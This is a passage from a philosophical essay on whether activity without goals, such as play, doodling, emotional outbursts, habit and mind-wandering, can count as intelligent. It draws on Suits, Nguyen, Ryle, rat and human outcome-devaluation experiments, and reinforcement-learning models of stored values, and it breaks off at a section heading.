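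Suits illustrates the difference with a dialogue. Smith wants to travel from A to C and is annoyed to learn of a rule against going through B, the quickest way. Jones wants to keep the rule and reach C before Robinson does, but he has no particular interest in being there. Smith can't see why anyone would want that, so Jones asks why Smith is going to C. Smith says there is a concert there and he likes concerts. Jones replies that he likes this sort of race. Neither man has a further reason to give, but Smith's journey is a means to something he enjoys, while Jones enjoys the journey itself.

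The number play has the same structure. If the mathematician only wanted a number that reads the same both ways, she could write down 1111. Instead she adds 59 to its reverse, and repeats this with each sum until the third addition gives 1111, because without that rule she would have nothing to do.

A runner might also say that her purpose is just to take part. Suits counts this as a goal too, but as a life goal, like wealth or glory, and not as part of the game. This goal explains why she looks for another race when the organisers cancel this one, but it doesn't make the running a means to some further result.

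### Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle

*Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of play, which helps answer whether the mathematician really wants her palindromes or only uses them to enjoy the play. An achievement player plays because she wants to win, or wants something that winning brings. A striving player takes on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. The same person can do both at once, as when someone plays poker for the money and for the fun of it.

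Nguyen uses racquetball as part of his evidence that striving play exists. He and his wife are evenly matched, and he imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. Someone who wanted to win as often as possible should accept, but Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse because the lessons would spoil their games. He also describes what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if the players try to win and are most fun when they fail. In one, everyone stumbles around with a paper bag on their head, trying to pull off the others' bags. The best part is when the last player left is still groping about, not realising that she has won.

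During the game, though, a striving player has to really want to win. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly. Whenever the father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him money in order to bankrupt him again. This makes sense if the aim is to prolong the fun, but it is an odd way to play, and a player who kept that aim in mind could never become absorbed in winning. So the player has to forget the larger purpose for a while and treat winning almost as a final end. Nguyen calls such goals disposable ends. Players who don't care about green tokens when they open the box may badly want them an hour later, then forget about them when they pack up the game.

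If this is right, the mathematician wants to reach the palindrome and also uses that goal to enjoy the play. While she is adding, she cares enough about reaching it to correct 365. But if a friend offered her a program that lists the answers for every number up to a million, she would probably turn it down, at least until she had finished playing.

Camp, in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, replies that disposable ends are common outside games, since people take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or to meet others. Camp also thinks that Nguyen wrongly pictures a person as a lasting self with settled goals who borrows temporary ones, when human agency is "fluid and fleeting". If Camp is right, it is harder to trace every game back to some permanent purpose of the player's, but players still have goals while they play.

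Striving play need not be done for its own sake. A person can run marathons for the struggle and want the struggle for her health. Whether an activity contains goals is therefore a separate question from whether it serves one. Professional poker does both, while the number play contains a goal but serves none. Lying in the sun on a doctor's orders serves a goal, although there is nothing to achieve while doing it. Activities that neither contain nor serve goals would be properly goalless. Games of Suits's kind are not among them, because they contain goals. Nguyen thinks Suits's analysis leaves out make-believe, which may involve no obstacles. He also contrasts rock climbing, in which each movement has to solve a problem presented by the rock, with dancing alone with headphones on.

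### Doodling, kicking doors and jiggling a knee

People sometimes do things deliberately without being able to give a reason. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defines an intentional action as one to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. She allows answers such as "For no particular reason" and "I was just doodling". She compares the question to asking how much money someone has in his pocket, which is still a proper question if the answer is "None".

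O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, rejects the comparison because having no reason is not a kind of reason, whereas nothing is an amount of money. On O'Brien's view, the doodler is more like someone who is asked why she stole the tarts and replies that she didn't steal them. The doodler is correcting the assumption that she had a reason. This matters a lot if one wants to define intentional action by means of the question. But Anscombe and O'Brien agree that people can knowingly and intentionally do something for no reason.

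Anscombe adds that the answer "for no particular reason" doesn't always make sense, because in some cases we could not understand the person who gave it. Suppose a woman carries all her chairs into the garden, lines them up in order of height, and gives this answer when asked why. Her neighbours would be baffled, surely in part because she must have compared the chairs and moved some of them twice. Something was guiding her, even if she had no further purpose. A doodle needs much less guidance, so it is easier to believe that someone drew it for no particular reason.

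Even a doodler may have small goals. If she is drawing a spiral, she may try to keep the lines from touching, and squeeze the next turn in more tightly when her pen slips. She has a goal for each part as she draws it, but no plan for the whole page.

In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse described another group of actions, which she called arational. According to Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, an action is arational if it is intentional, the agent does not do it for a reason, and she would not have done it if she hadn't been in the grip of an emotion. For example, people shout at objects in anger, jump for joy and tear their clothes in grief. Hursthouse was arguing against the view, associated with Donald Davidson, that we explain an action by finding a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. That works for a man who kicks a vending machine because he wants his crisps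 and thinks a kick will free them. But if he kicks a door because he is furious, Hursthouse argues, the matching belief would have to be absurd, perhaps that the kick will make the door sorry.

The man may be kicking the door to let off steam, as some people do. If so, he would settle for kicking a cushion, or stop if he found that kicking only made him angrier. But many people who kick doors have no such plan. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015) defends Hursthouse on this point, arguing that pairs of beliefs and desires are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions.

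*Emotional Actions Without Goals* shifts the discussion from missing reasons to missing goals. One of its examples is a widow or widower who rolls around in the dead spouse's clothes. The mourner is not trying to bring anything about, but would stop at once and look for the right clothes if these turned out to be a stranger's. So a standard guides the action even though the action serves no further purpose. Jumping for joy is a better example of an action without a goal, because nobody who does it tries again if the first jump was too low.

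Some movements escape the notice of the person making them. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains, Anscombe's question "Why?" does not apply when the agent is unaware of doing the thing. If someone asks a man why he is jiggling his knee, he may say, "I didn't realise I was." On this account he was not doing it intentionally. But an unnoticed movement can still have a goal. People scratch without noticing, and their fingers go to the place that itches, move if the itch moves, and stop when it stops. A jiggling knee seems to have no target of this kind. The answer in each case depends partly on which of these questions one is asking:

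| Activity | Is it intentional, for Anscombe? | Does the person have a reason? | Does a state or standard guide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing with numbers | Yes | Yes, she enjoys it | Yes, finding a palindrome |
| Idle doodling | Yes | No | In places, such as the spiral |
| Rolling in a dead spouse's clothes | Yes | No, for Hursthouse | Yes, they must be the right clothes |
| Jumping for joy | Yes | No, for Hursthouse | Hardly at all |
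| Scratching without noticing | No | None that she is aware of | Yes, stopping the itch |
| Jiggling a knee without noticing | No | None that he is aware of | Apparently not |

So a person can act deliberately with almost no goal, and pursue a goal without acting deliberately.

### Does everything serve some goal?

A sceptic might say that even the person jumping for joy has a goal, and that we just haven't found the right description. A mathematical trick seems to prove this. In economics and AI, a utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Theorists often describe an agent as pursuing a goal when it acts to make this number as high as possible.

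Suppose that a doodler has just finished a drawing, and call it d*. Now define a utility function U as follows:

U(d) = 1 if d = d*, and U(d) = 0 for every other drawing d.

The doodler's drawing scores 1 under U, and any other drawing she could have made would have scored 0. By that measure, she has achieved her goal perfectly.

On this argument, she could not have failed, because if she had drawn a cat instead, we would have defined a function that gives 1 to that cat. We can also define a function that gives 1 to lying still in a pipe, which a rock maximises, so if the argument shows that doodlers have goals, it shows that rocks do too.

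Suppose the doodler is shading squares on a ten-by-ten grid. She can shade or leave each of the 100 squares, so there are 2^100 possible patterns, or about 10^30, and for each one there is a function like U that gives it the top score. Saying that she is maximising one of these functions, without saying which, rules out none of the patterns. If we instead suggest that she wants the left and right halves to mirror each other, only 2^50 patterns fit, because her shading of the left half determines the 50 squares on the right. That is about one pattern in 10^15, so if her finished grid is symmetrical, we have learned something about her.

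This gives us a first test of whether to ascribe a goal, the one behind Dennett's intentional stance. The test is whether supposing that the doodler has the goal helps to predict what she will do. Someone who has watched her shade the left half and thinks she wants symmetry can predict every square on the right. He needn't get them all right, since people make mistakes. Tossing a coin for each square would give about 25 correct out of 50, so 45 would be far better than chance. The function U doesn't help him predict, because he can't write it down until she has finished.

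The other test asks whether her behaviour would change if her means failed. Suppose someone jogs her elbow and she shades a square she hadn't meant to. If she wants symmetry, she can rub it out or shade the matching square on the other side. If she is shading idly, she will probably carry on. The example also shows why U doesn't help the sceptic, who needs a claim that is both informative and true of everyone. If we fix U in advance, it implies that she will undo any departure from d*, which is false of most doodlers. If we choose a new function after her elbow is jogged, it will fit whatever she does, so it is uninformative.

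The two tests can give different results if we apply the first only in ordinary circumstances. That is how the diner at the next table could misread the mathematician's adding. Prediction is better evidence when the observer has changed something, for instance by telling the mathematician that the restaurant has thrown the bill away.

In a less artificial version of the objection, people doodle and play for pleasure, so pleasure is always the goal. In some cases this is right. A woman who doodles only to relieve her boredom will gladly put down her pen when someone hands her a crossword. But it doesn't follow that enjoyment is always a separate result of the activity, as the fee was of the commissioned proof. Aristotle thought that pleasure completes an activity as a further end that comes along with it, like the bloom on someone in the prime of life. He left open whether we live for the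 sake of pleasure or want pleasure for the sake of living, because he could not see how to separate the two. The mathematician might well turn down the crossword, even if she expected to enjoy it as much, because she wants to find out what happens to 60.

### If nobody can measure goals objectively

Both tests assume that an observer can say in advance which goals are possible and what would count as pursuing them. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this. They claim that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and the problems with cheese discussed earlier are only part of their argument. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. An observer then can't tell whether the mouse wants to reach the black hole or is just wandering. A similar problem arises with the woman who doodles to pass the time until a meeting ends, because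 the time will pass whatever she draws.

Inferring a goal from behavior is harder still when others are involved. Suppose two mice are after the same piece of cheese and one walks away. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, an observer needs to know what this mouse expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects in turn. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations soon become unmanageable. People playing racquetball bluff too, so an observer may learn little from a single shot about what a player is trying to do.

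Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned, and the program did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take too many different internal forms for such a method to find it. They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the creature that has it. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is in fact looking for cheese, and a therapist may tell a client that she is really searching for recognition.

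The experiment is fairly weak evidence. The researchers acknowledge that their program may have been the wrong kind for the job. A person could also find out what one of these networks had learned by giving it examples from both tasks and seeing which it sorted correctly. Someone who can't identify a system's goal by examining its internals could still find it by experiment.

The argument about observers is more serious. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, and that several models may fit equally well. They think such measurements can still be useful if people state their assumptions. Speed similarly depends on what it is measured against. A passenger in a moving train has a speed of zero relative to her seat and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Physicists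 have an exact rule for converting between the two figures, but nobody has such a rule for goals.

If goals depend on the observer, there may be no single answer to whether a doodler has one. One observer may look at each line and find her trying to close a loop, while another looks at the whole page and finds no plan. This would not help the sceptic who says that everything serves some goal, because that is also a claim about what goals people have regardless of who is looking. Some descriptions would still be better than others. Once two observers agree to ask whether the doodler wants symmetry, they can jog her elbow and check whether she corrects the drawing to restore it.

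The consequences are more awkward for anyone who defines intelligence by goals. If an observer's choice of model affects whether a system has a goal, then under that definition it also affects whether the system is intelligent. Two people could watch the same woman doodling and disagree about whether she was using her intelligence, without either being mistaken about her.

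## Is acting from habit intelligent?

We can usually name a goal that a habit once served, whereas it is hard to say what a person doodling is after, if anything. The question is whether the habit's original goal still makes any difference. If a mathematician adds up a restaurant bill quickly and correctly out of habit, although her friend has already paid, has she acted intelligently?

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, suggests that acting from habit is not intelligent. He contrasts walking along a pavement, which adults do without minding their steps, with a mountaineer's walk over icy rocks in the dark and a high wind. The mountaineer thinks about what he is doing and is ready for emergencies. He tends not to repeat mistakes, and when a new trick works, he keeps it and tries to improve it. As he walks, he teaches himself to walk in those conditions. When people act merely from habit,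 Ryle writes, "one performance is a replica of its predecessors", whereas an intelligent performance is modified by the ones before it.

Ryle thinks we acquire habits by drill and skills by training. Drill consists of repeating the same thing. Training involves repetition too, but the teacher also criticises and sets an example, so that pupils develop their own judgement. A trained marksman can still hit the target when the wind picks up or the target moves.

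*Habit* (2022) turns these remarks into a definition. A learned disposition is a habit if and only if the behaviour it produces is repeated, automatic and uniform, and a skill if and only if that behaviour is modified, mindful and multiform. It follows that no habit is intelligent. The restaurant bill, however, doesn't fit either definition neatly. The mathematician has added up hundreds of bills and does it without thinking about whether to, but she has probably never seen this column of figures before. Her behaviour is therefore uniform only if we describe it as "adding up the bill" and not as the sum she did.

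### What "automatic" means

Hertzberg (2023) argues in *Acting automatically* that Ryle fails to distinguish two senses of "automatic". Sometimes we use the word to explain a mistake. A man leaves home with his briefcase and a bag of rubbish, drops the briefcase in the bin and carries the rubbish to work. If he says he did it automatically, he means he wasn't paying attention when he should have been. But a man might also say that he sets the office burglar alarm automatically, or that he finds his way through London traffic automatically while discussing Kant. Here he uses the word to explain why he acts so reliably or with so little effort.

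Ryle says that someone acting from habit does not exercise care. Hertzberg replies that saying this criticizes the person, whereas saying that someone does not *need* to exercise care praises them. Since almost everything we do well is partly automatic, Hertzberg doubts that we can sort actions into habitual and intelligent ones. The mathematician's sum is automatic in both senses, because she adds with an expert's ease and the bill she is adding no longer matters.

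Ryle may not have meant to call all automatic behavior unintelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* gives the example of a puppy that learns to sit on command and, with luck, comes to do so automatically. The puppy then knows how to behave, in Ryle's technical sense of "knowing how".

### Can a habit be flexible?

*Habit* discusses a more direct objection from the philosopher Nathan Brett, who argued that some habits demand attention. A dentist, for example, can make it a habit to wash her hands with great care. One can answer him with a distinction from the same paper. Saying that Smith has a habit of playing tennis twice a week explains what gets her onto the court but implies nothing about how she plays her shots, whereas saying that she has a habit of hitting the ball in a certain way describes the shot itself.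 Perhaps the dentist's habit likewise only gets her to the sink, and she then washes her hands attentively.

Brett's other example is harder to answer this way. People walking down a street step over kerbs and round each other, usually without thinking about it. These adjustments are part of the walking, so habit, and not only attention, guides the walk once it has started.

Huffermann (2024), in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, argues that no action exactly copies an earlier one. In a study published in 1930, the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein recorded professional blacksmiths striking a chisel. The hammer followed much the same path with each blow, but the smiths' joint angles varied a good deal. Bernstein called this "repetition without repetition". Huffermann concludes that habits and skills differ only in degree, and that all animal behaviour belongs on the same scale.

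Bernstein's result shows that the body adjusts even a very familiar movement while making it. If one joint is slightly out of place, another compensates, and the hammer still lands where it should. But Ryle could accept this, because his complaint was that a person acting from habit does the same thing whether or not it is a good idea. A smith might adjust his elbow perfectly while hammering a piece of metal that nobody wants.

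Fridland, in *Longer, Smaller, Faster Stronger*, defends the intelligence of automatic skills by looking at how people learn sequences of movements. Healthy people who practise pressing keys in the order A B C A B C usually end up with two groups, ABC and ABC, with a short pause between them. If practice only strengthened the link between each key and the next, the six presses would fuse into one long unit. Fridland infers that learning the sequence depends on two processes. One joins neighbouring movements and involves the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The other divides the sequence at sensible points and involves the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and control.

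The divisions become harder to detect with practice, but even after thousands of repetitions they show up again if the person has to do another task at the same time. Limited memory cannot be the only reason for them, since people divide even sequences of four movements. Fridland thinks they let a skilled person intervene in the middle of an action. For example, a cyclist can lean into a bend a little less than usual when there is a car in the next lane, which would be hard if the whole turn were a single fixed movement.

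Brain scans give only indirect evidence, because a region that helps with planning may do other things too. But Fridland is surely right that it would be odd to call a beginner's wobbling more intelligent than an expert's riding just because the beginner has to think about it. This argument defends skill, though, which Fridland still contrasts with habit. It explains how the mathematician can add intelligently without concentrating, but not why she should be adding at all.

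### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have a test, called outcome devaluation, for the part of the problem that Fridland leaves open. They train an animal to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the animal keeps doing it.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two experiments of this kind. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, and after a few rounds these rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times, so the pellets were not paired with illness. When the rats returned to the lever, those that had been made ill after eating pellets pressed it less than the others.

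The lever delivered nothing during the test. If it had still delivered pellets, a rat could have learned to stop pressing simply because each press brought a nasty one. To stop pressing without getting any pellets, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. A rat that did this had been pressing with the pellets as its goal, in the sense used here, because its behaviour changed when they lost their value.

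A year later, Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. This is the standard evidence that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports a similar result in rats given amphetamine before training, which makes habits form sooner. After the reward had been paired with illness, these rats pressed the lever as much as rats that still liked the reward, but they went to the food tray less often. When the lever began to deliver the reward again, the rats that had received no further drug pressed less.

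Even in rats, habit depends on more than the amount of training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some, even after at least 100 training sessions. By contrast, in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats adjusted to the reward's loss of value after one session but no longer did by the sixth. In that experiment, the lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial, which gave the rats a clear signal to press.

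Dickinson suggested in 1985 that whether behaviour is goal-directed or habitual depends on whether the animal still notices that its behaviour affects what it gets. A rat that is new to the lever presses at an uneven rate, and gets more food when it presses more. A well-practised rat presses steadily, so it can no longer compare what it gets at different rates. On this view, the same movement can be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another, because they learned it under different conditions.

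### Stored and computed values

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of this contrast. A model-free system stores a single value for each action and updates it whenever it takes that action. A model-based system keeps a model of what each action leads to, and works out the action's value from what those results are worth now.

A simple rule for updating a stored value is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

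where α, the learning rate, determines how far each experience moves the value. Suppose that α is 0.2, that every press brings a pellet, and that a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. The stored value of pressing starts at 0 and rises to 2 after one press, 3.6 after two and 4.88 after three. After 30 presses it is 9.99, which we can round to 10. The rat's only alternative is to groom itself, which is worth 2, so it presses.

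Now the pellets make the rat ill, and their value drops to −5. A rat that uses a model multiplies the probability that a press brings a pellet by the pellet's new value and gets 1 × (−5) = −5. This is less than the value of grooming, which is 2, so the rat grooms without having to press the lever first.

For a rat that relies on the stored value, pressing is still worth 10. The rat has learned to dislike the pellets, but the rule changes the value of pressing only when the rat presses. What happens next depends on whether the lever still delivers pellets:

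| Presses since the illness | Stored value if no pellets come | Stored value if pellets come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5.12 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 1.68 | (has stopped) |

If no pellets come, each press earns 0 and the rat switches to grooming after eight presses. A rat that had never been ill would do the same, which is why experimenters compare the two groups. If the bad pellets come, each press earns −5 and the rat gives up after four. This matches the behavior of the rats that cut back only once the lever was delivering the reward again.

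Stored values go out of date whenever things change, but using them takes little computation, because the rat only has to compare two numbers. A system that works out consequences may have to look many steps ahead, and just ten choices in a row between two options give 1,024 possible sequences.

The stored-value rat, then, has some connection to a goal. Its pressing responds to results, but only after it has experienced them. The present worth of the pellets does not guide its first few presses, although the worth of pellets has guided its learning over a longer period. The mathematician may be in a similar position if checking bills has saved her money in the past and the value she has stored for checking has not yet adjusted to her friend's generosity.

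### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

The rat result has been surprisingly hard to repeat with people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one until they were sick of it. Volunteers with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing. Three later teams used the same task or a very similar one, and none found that the extra training made a difference.

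Two of those teams nevertheless thought they had found habits. Most of their participants hadn't changed their pressing much after either one or three days of training, so the researchers proposed that one day was enough to form a habit and that more training added little.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many participants still wanted the snack. They knew they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, and others may have pressed keys because there was nothing else to do. In all these cases, people would have had a reason to press, even though they behaved like the rats with a habit.

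To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money. They analyzed data from 107 students, 55 who trained for one day and 52 who trained for three. Each of two abstract pictures signaled which key to press, and pressing it earned the students either diamonds or gold bars, which added equally to their pay. Then the students saw a message announcing a crisis in which one of the two would now reduce their money. In the test that followed, they could press the keys as often as they liked, but no diamonds or gold bars appeared.

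Students trained for one day and those trained for three both pressed far less for the reward that would now cost them money, and the length of training had no reliable effect on the size of the drop. A statistical analysis placed 71 of the 107 students in a group that had clearly adjusted, and most of the other 36 had adjusted to some extent. If anything, longer training seemed to help, since 40 of the 52 students with three days' practice were in the clearly adjusted group, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day's.

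The students who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate the costly reward as less unpleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the two snack studies. The less a participant had gone off one snack compared with the other, the less their pressing changed. They also found that the sorting method counted a few of their own students as insensitive to the costly reward even though they had stopped pressing for it altogether. These students had pressed so little to begin with that the drop was tiny.

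These correlations are modest, and no comparison group did the original task with food. Being told that gold now costs money may also prompt people to think in a way that a full stomach doesn't. Even so, the study makes it hard to treat continued pressing as proof of habit unless the experimenter has checked that the person no longer wants the result.

Another kind of test leaves the reward as good as ever but makes the action a poor way to get it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments. During training, people had a 60 per cent chance of winning coins in any second in which they responded and no chance if they did nothing. In the test, responding still won coins 60 per cent of the time, but doing nothing won them 90 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, with 50 people,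 one response had four times as much training as the other. The share of seconds in which people responded fell from 90 to 38 per cent for the well-practised response and from 88 to 36 per cent for the other, so the extra practice made no difference. There was no overall sign of habit in the other two experiments either.

### Giving people less time

Perhaps people form habits but can override them when they have time to think. In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues taught people to give a particular response to each of four symbols, then swapped the responses for two of them. People who had practised for four days made more of the old responses than people who had practised once, but only when they had very little time to prepare. The devaluation test might therefore have failed to find habits because it let people take their time.

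Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* by combining time pressure with both tests. Two groups, of 29 and 28 adults, completed the same 1,440 training trials over six days. They played Sam, a character who liked meeting people and being out in nature. Four coloured buildings stood for organisations that offered Sam one or the other, and the participants had to learn whether to phone or cycle to each.

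On the seventh day, the first group learned that Sam was bored with either people or nature, and that they should not respond to buildings that led to the subject that bored him. The second group learned that two of the organisations now wanted Sam to get in touch by the other method. In both tests, participants had to respond on the last of three tones, and the building appeared between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds before they could press.

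The group with the new contact methods behaved as Hardwick and colleagues would have predicted. When they had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right on 89 per cent of trials with unchanged buildings but only 64 per cent with changed ones. When they had 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, they gave the old responses 28 percentage points less often.

The group that had to hold back, however, correctly did nothing on about 83 per cent of the trials where Sam no longer wanted the result, even when they had the least time to respond. Their mistaken responses rose by about six percentage points when they had longer to think, but two people who were doing the opposite of what the instructions said accounted for much of this rise.

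Raw mistakes can mislead here, because people in a hurry often fail to press anything. Rafei and colleagues therefore also calculated a habit index. For the devaluation test it is

1 − (share of wanted results responded to − share of unwanted results responded to)

so someone who always responds for what Sam wants and never for what Sam doesn't want scores 0, and someone who responds equally to both scores 1. A similar index for the other test compares correct responses to unchanged buildings with old responses to changed ones. The estimates were roughly as follows:

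| Time to prepare | Unwanted result | Changed response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 seconds | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.8–1.1 seconds | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 1.1–1.4 seconds | 0.32 | 0.10 |

By this measure, both groups did better with more time, but the people who had to hold back improved much less. If their errors came mainly from a fast habit that slower thinking can overrule, a second of thought should have removed most of them. Rafei and colleagues suspect that some participants had forgotten which building led to what, or had never really taken in that Sam's tastes had changed. Before the final test, participants could match only 79 per cent of the buildings with their results, down from 93 per cent on the first day, although they then had to practise the ones they got wrong.

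The experiment had no group with little training, so it can't show that six days of practice caused the old responses. Those responses may also have had a goal. A person with a third of a second to answer may be trying to contact the organisation correctly but have only the old method ready. The mistake would then be more like dialling a friend's old phone number than calling someone you no longer want to speak to.

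This doesn't show that people lack habits outside the laboratory, where they may repeat an action for 20 years rather than three days. But it does mean we should be slower to assume that a pointless-looking action has no goal. The mathematician might add up the bill because she likes adding, in which case the adding belongs with her number play.

### Where the intelligence might be

Suppose, though, that it really is a habit. Of the features Coelho Mollo looks for in an intelligent system, the one habit best satisfies is adaptiveness, because habits come from past experience. Habit is only partly flexible. She can handle an unfamiliar column of figures as easily as a walker handles a kerb, but she doesn't respond to the fact that the total no longer matters.

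This gives different answers for how she adds and whether she adds. Carrying the right digits takes the same skill as it would if she were about to pay, so there is no good reason to call it less intelligent. But there is reason to call starting to add less intelligent, because nothing in the present situation makes it worth doing.

Even if the intelligence lies in learning the habit, that doesn't make every act done from it intelligent. Checking bills may be a sensible habit. If one bill in 20 overcharges her by £10, checking saves her 50p a time on average, and deciding whether each bill deserves a check might take more effort than it saves. That is a reason to keep the habit despite an occasional useless sum, but it doesn't make the useless sum intelligent. Similarly, a sailor who reads the time of high water from a printed table benefits from the intelligence of whoever calculated it,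 and he would still be relying on their work if he opened the table for the wrong port.

The kind of learning behind a habit also matters. A one-line arithmetic rule for updating a stored value can produce a useful habit in a system that understands nothing about why the habit is useful. Ryle's trained marksman has learned something that lets him cope when conditions change, which is a better reason to call him intelligent.

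The remaining possibility is that a habit is intelligent because the person can interrupt it. The man discussing Kant in London traffic would presumably brake if a child ran into the road, and the mathematician would probably put down her pen if her friend reminded her the bill was paid. But the ability to stop is the mathematician's, and it would make the adding itself more intelligent only if she were using it, by keeping some sort of watch on whether to continue. Then her adding would no longer be a clear example of cognition without a goal, because it would stop once she noticed it served no purpose.

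## Can thinking that nobody directs be intelligent?

On her walk home, the mathematician doesn't monitor her thoughts as she might while doing a sum. They drift from her friend's job to a song to the rain until the shorter proof occurs to her. Psychologists call this mind-wandering, and most define it as thought unrelated to what a person is doing or to what is happening around them.

Irving (2016), in *Mind-wandering is unguided attention*, sets out a puzzle. Mind-wandering seems purposeless, since people contrast it with goal-directed thought almost by definition, yet people's minds often wander to their goals. Irving and Thompson, in *The Philosophy of Mind-Wandering*, describe an experiment in which psychologists told people to expect a quiz on the names of US states after a concentration task. During the task, about 70 per cent of these people's wandering thoughts were about geography,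 compared with less than 10 per cent in the comparison groups. The goal of doing well in the quiz evidently caused these thoughts, so it seems odd to call them purposeless.

Irving answers that a goal can cause a thought without guiding it. Someone's attention is guided if she would feel pulled back to her topic after a distraction. Irving and Thompson imagine a mathematician constructing a proof in a busy library. When students shuffle their papers, she feels frustrated and returns to her work. On our mathematician's walk home, by contrast, nothing pulls her back to the song once she starts thinking about rain. The proof may have come to mind because it was unfinished, but that didn't keep her thoughts on it. Similarly, hunger can make someone out for a stroll notice a bakery, even though she isn't walking there.

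This fits the definition of a goal used so far. A goal-directed train of thought corrects itself when it goes off course, which a wandering one can't do because it has no course. It also explains why rumination differs from mind-wandering. If a teacher broods all the way home about a difficult pupil, her thoughts are guided because they keep returning to him, even if she wishes she could stop.

On Irving's account, the mathematician's mind is no longer wandering if she starts working out her new step and is annoyed when a cyclist's bell breaks her concentration. The undirected part of the episode may therefore end almost as soon as the idea arrives.

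### Letting the mind go

*Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind* (2024) gives two counterexamples to Irving's account. In the first, a man on a treadmill in an empty gym watches a mildly interesting television programme for ten minutes. Any noise would have distracted him, and he wouldn't have felt pulled back to the programme, but the gym stays quiet. His attention is unguided, yet his mind doesn't wander. In the second, a woman reading a novel drifts from a description of food to a meal she once ate, and then to fantasies of becoming a celebrity chef. She keeps feeling pulled back to the book but fails to return to it. Her mind is wandering even though her attention counts as guided by Irving's test.

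The paper proposes instead that a person's mind wanders when she could direct her attention but leaves it to other forces. Similarly, someone who lets a friend carry her isn't doing the carrying, but she could stop it. A person who ruminates can't stop, so rumination still isn't wandering. The proposal also explains how people can let their minds wander on purpose, which they say they were doing in up to 40 per cent of reports in laboratory studies.

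The gym example suggests that unguided attention isn't enough for mind-wandering. But wandering thoughts don't gain a goal just because the thinker allows them. A bored student may let her mind wander to get through a lecture, but that reason doesn't determine whether she thinks next about groceries or a camping trip.

In *Vigilance and mind wandering*, Murray defends psychologists' usual definition of mind wandering. Any task that takes time requires some watching for signs that one should change course, and Murray says a mind wanders when thoughts unrelated to the task interfere with this watching. These thoughts often concern the person's goals, because thinking about those is a better use of attention than a familiar task. Someone crossing a campus for the thousandth time gains little by attending to her steps, so she is more likely to think about something that would benefit from the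 time, such as a colleague's tricky objection. Murray still considers mind wandering purposeless, because nobody can complete it or fail at it.

This explains well why the proof came up on the walk. But Murray's category is too broad to help us decide whether goalless thought can be intelligent. It includes rumination, and even some cases where a person mentally switches to another task. For example, a student who works steadily through a calculus problem during a lecture is thinking about something unrelated to the lecture, but her thinking clearly has a goal.

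The choice of definition also affects the evidence, because researchers in most experiments ask people whether their thoughts were off the task, not whether the thoughts were drifting. *Mind-Wandering*, a philosophical guide to the subject, describes a study in which Mills, Irving and colleagues used a phone app to ask people about what they had just been thinking. They found that whether a thought was unguided was independent of whether it was off the task.

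### Undirected or unconscious?

Undirected thought can be conscious. The mathematician is conscious of the job, the song and the rain, although nothing directs her from one to the next. She may even know that her mind is wandering, as people do when they notice they have drifted from their book and let the drifting continue.

Thinking can also be unconscious and still be directed. A man trying to remember an actor's name can't observe or report how his memory produces one, just as a language model may carry out computation that its output doesn't describe. But the process serves his goal of finding the right name, and he rejects the wrong ones and tries again.

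Sudden ideas make it easy to confuse the two. The mathematician knows that the idea arrived while her mind was wandering, but she can't tell by introspection what produced it. The wandering may have led to it, or an unconscious process that had been working on the proof all evening may have produced it while her mind happened to be wandering.

### How a break might help

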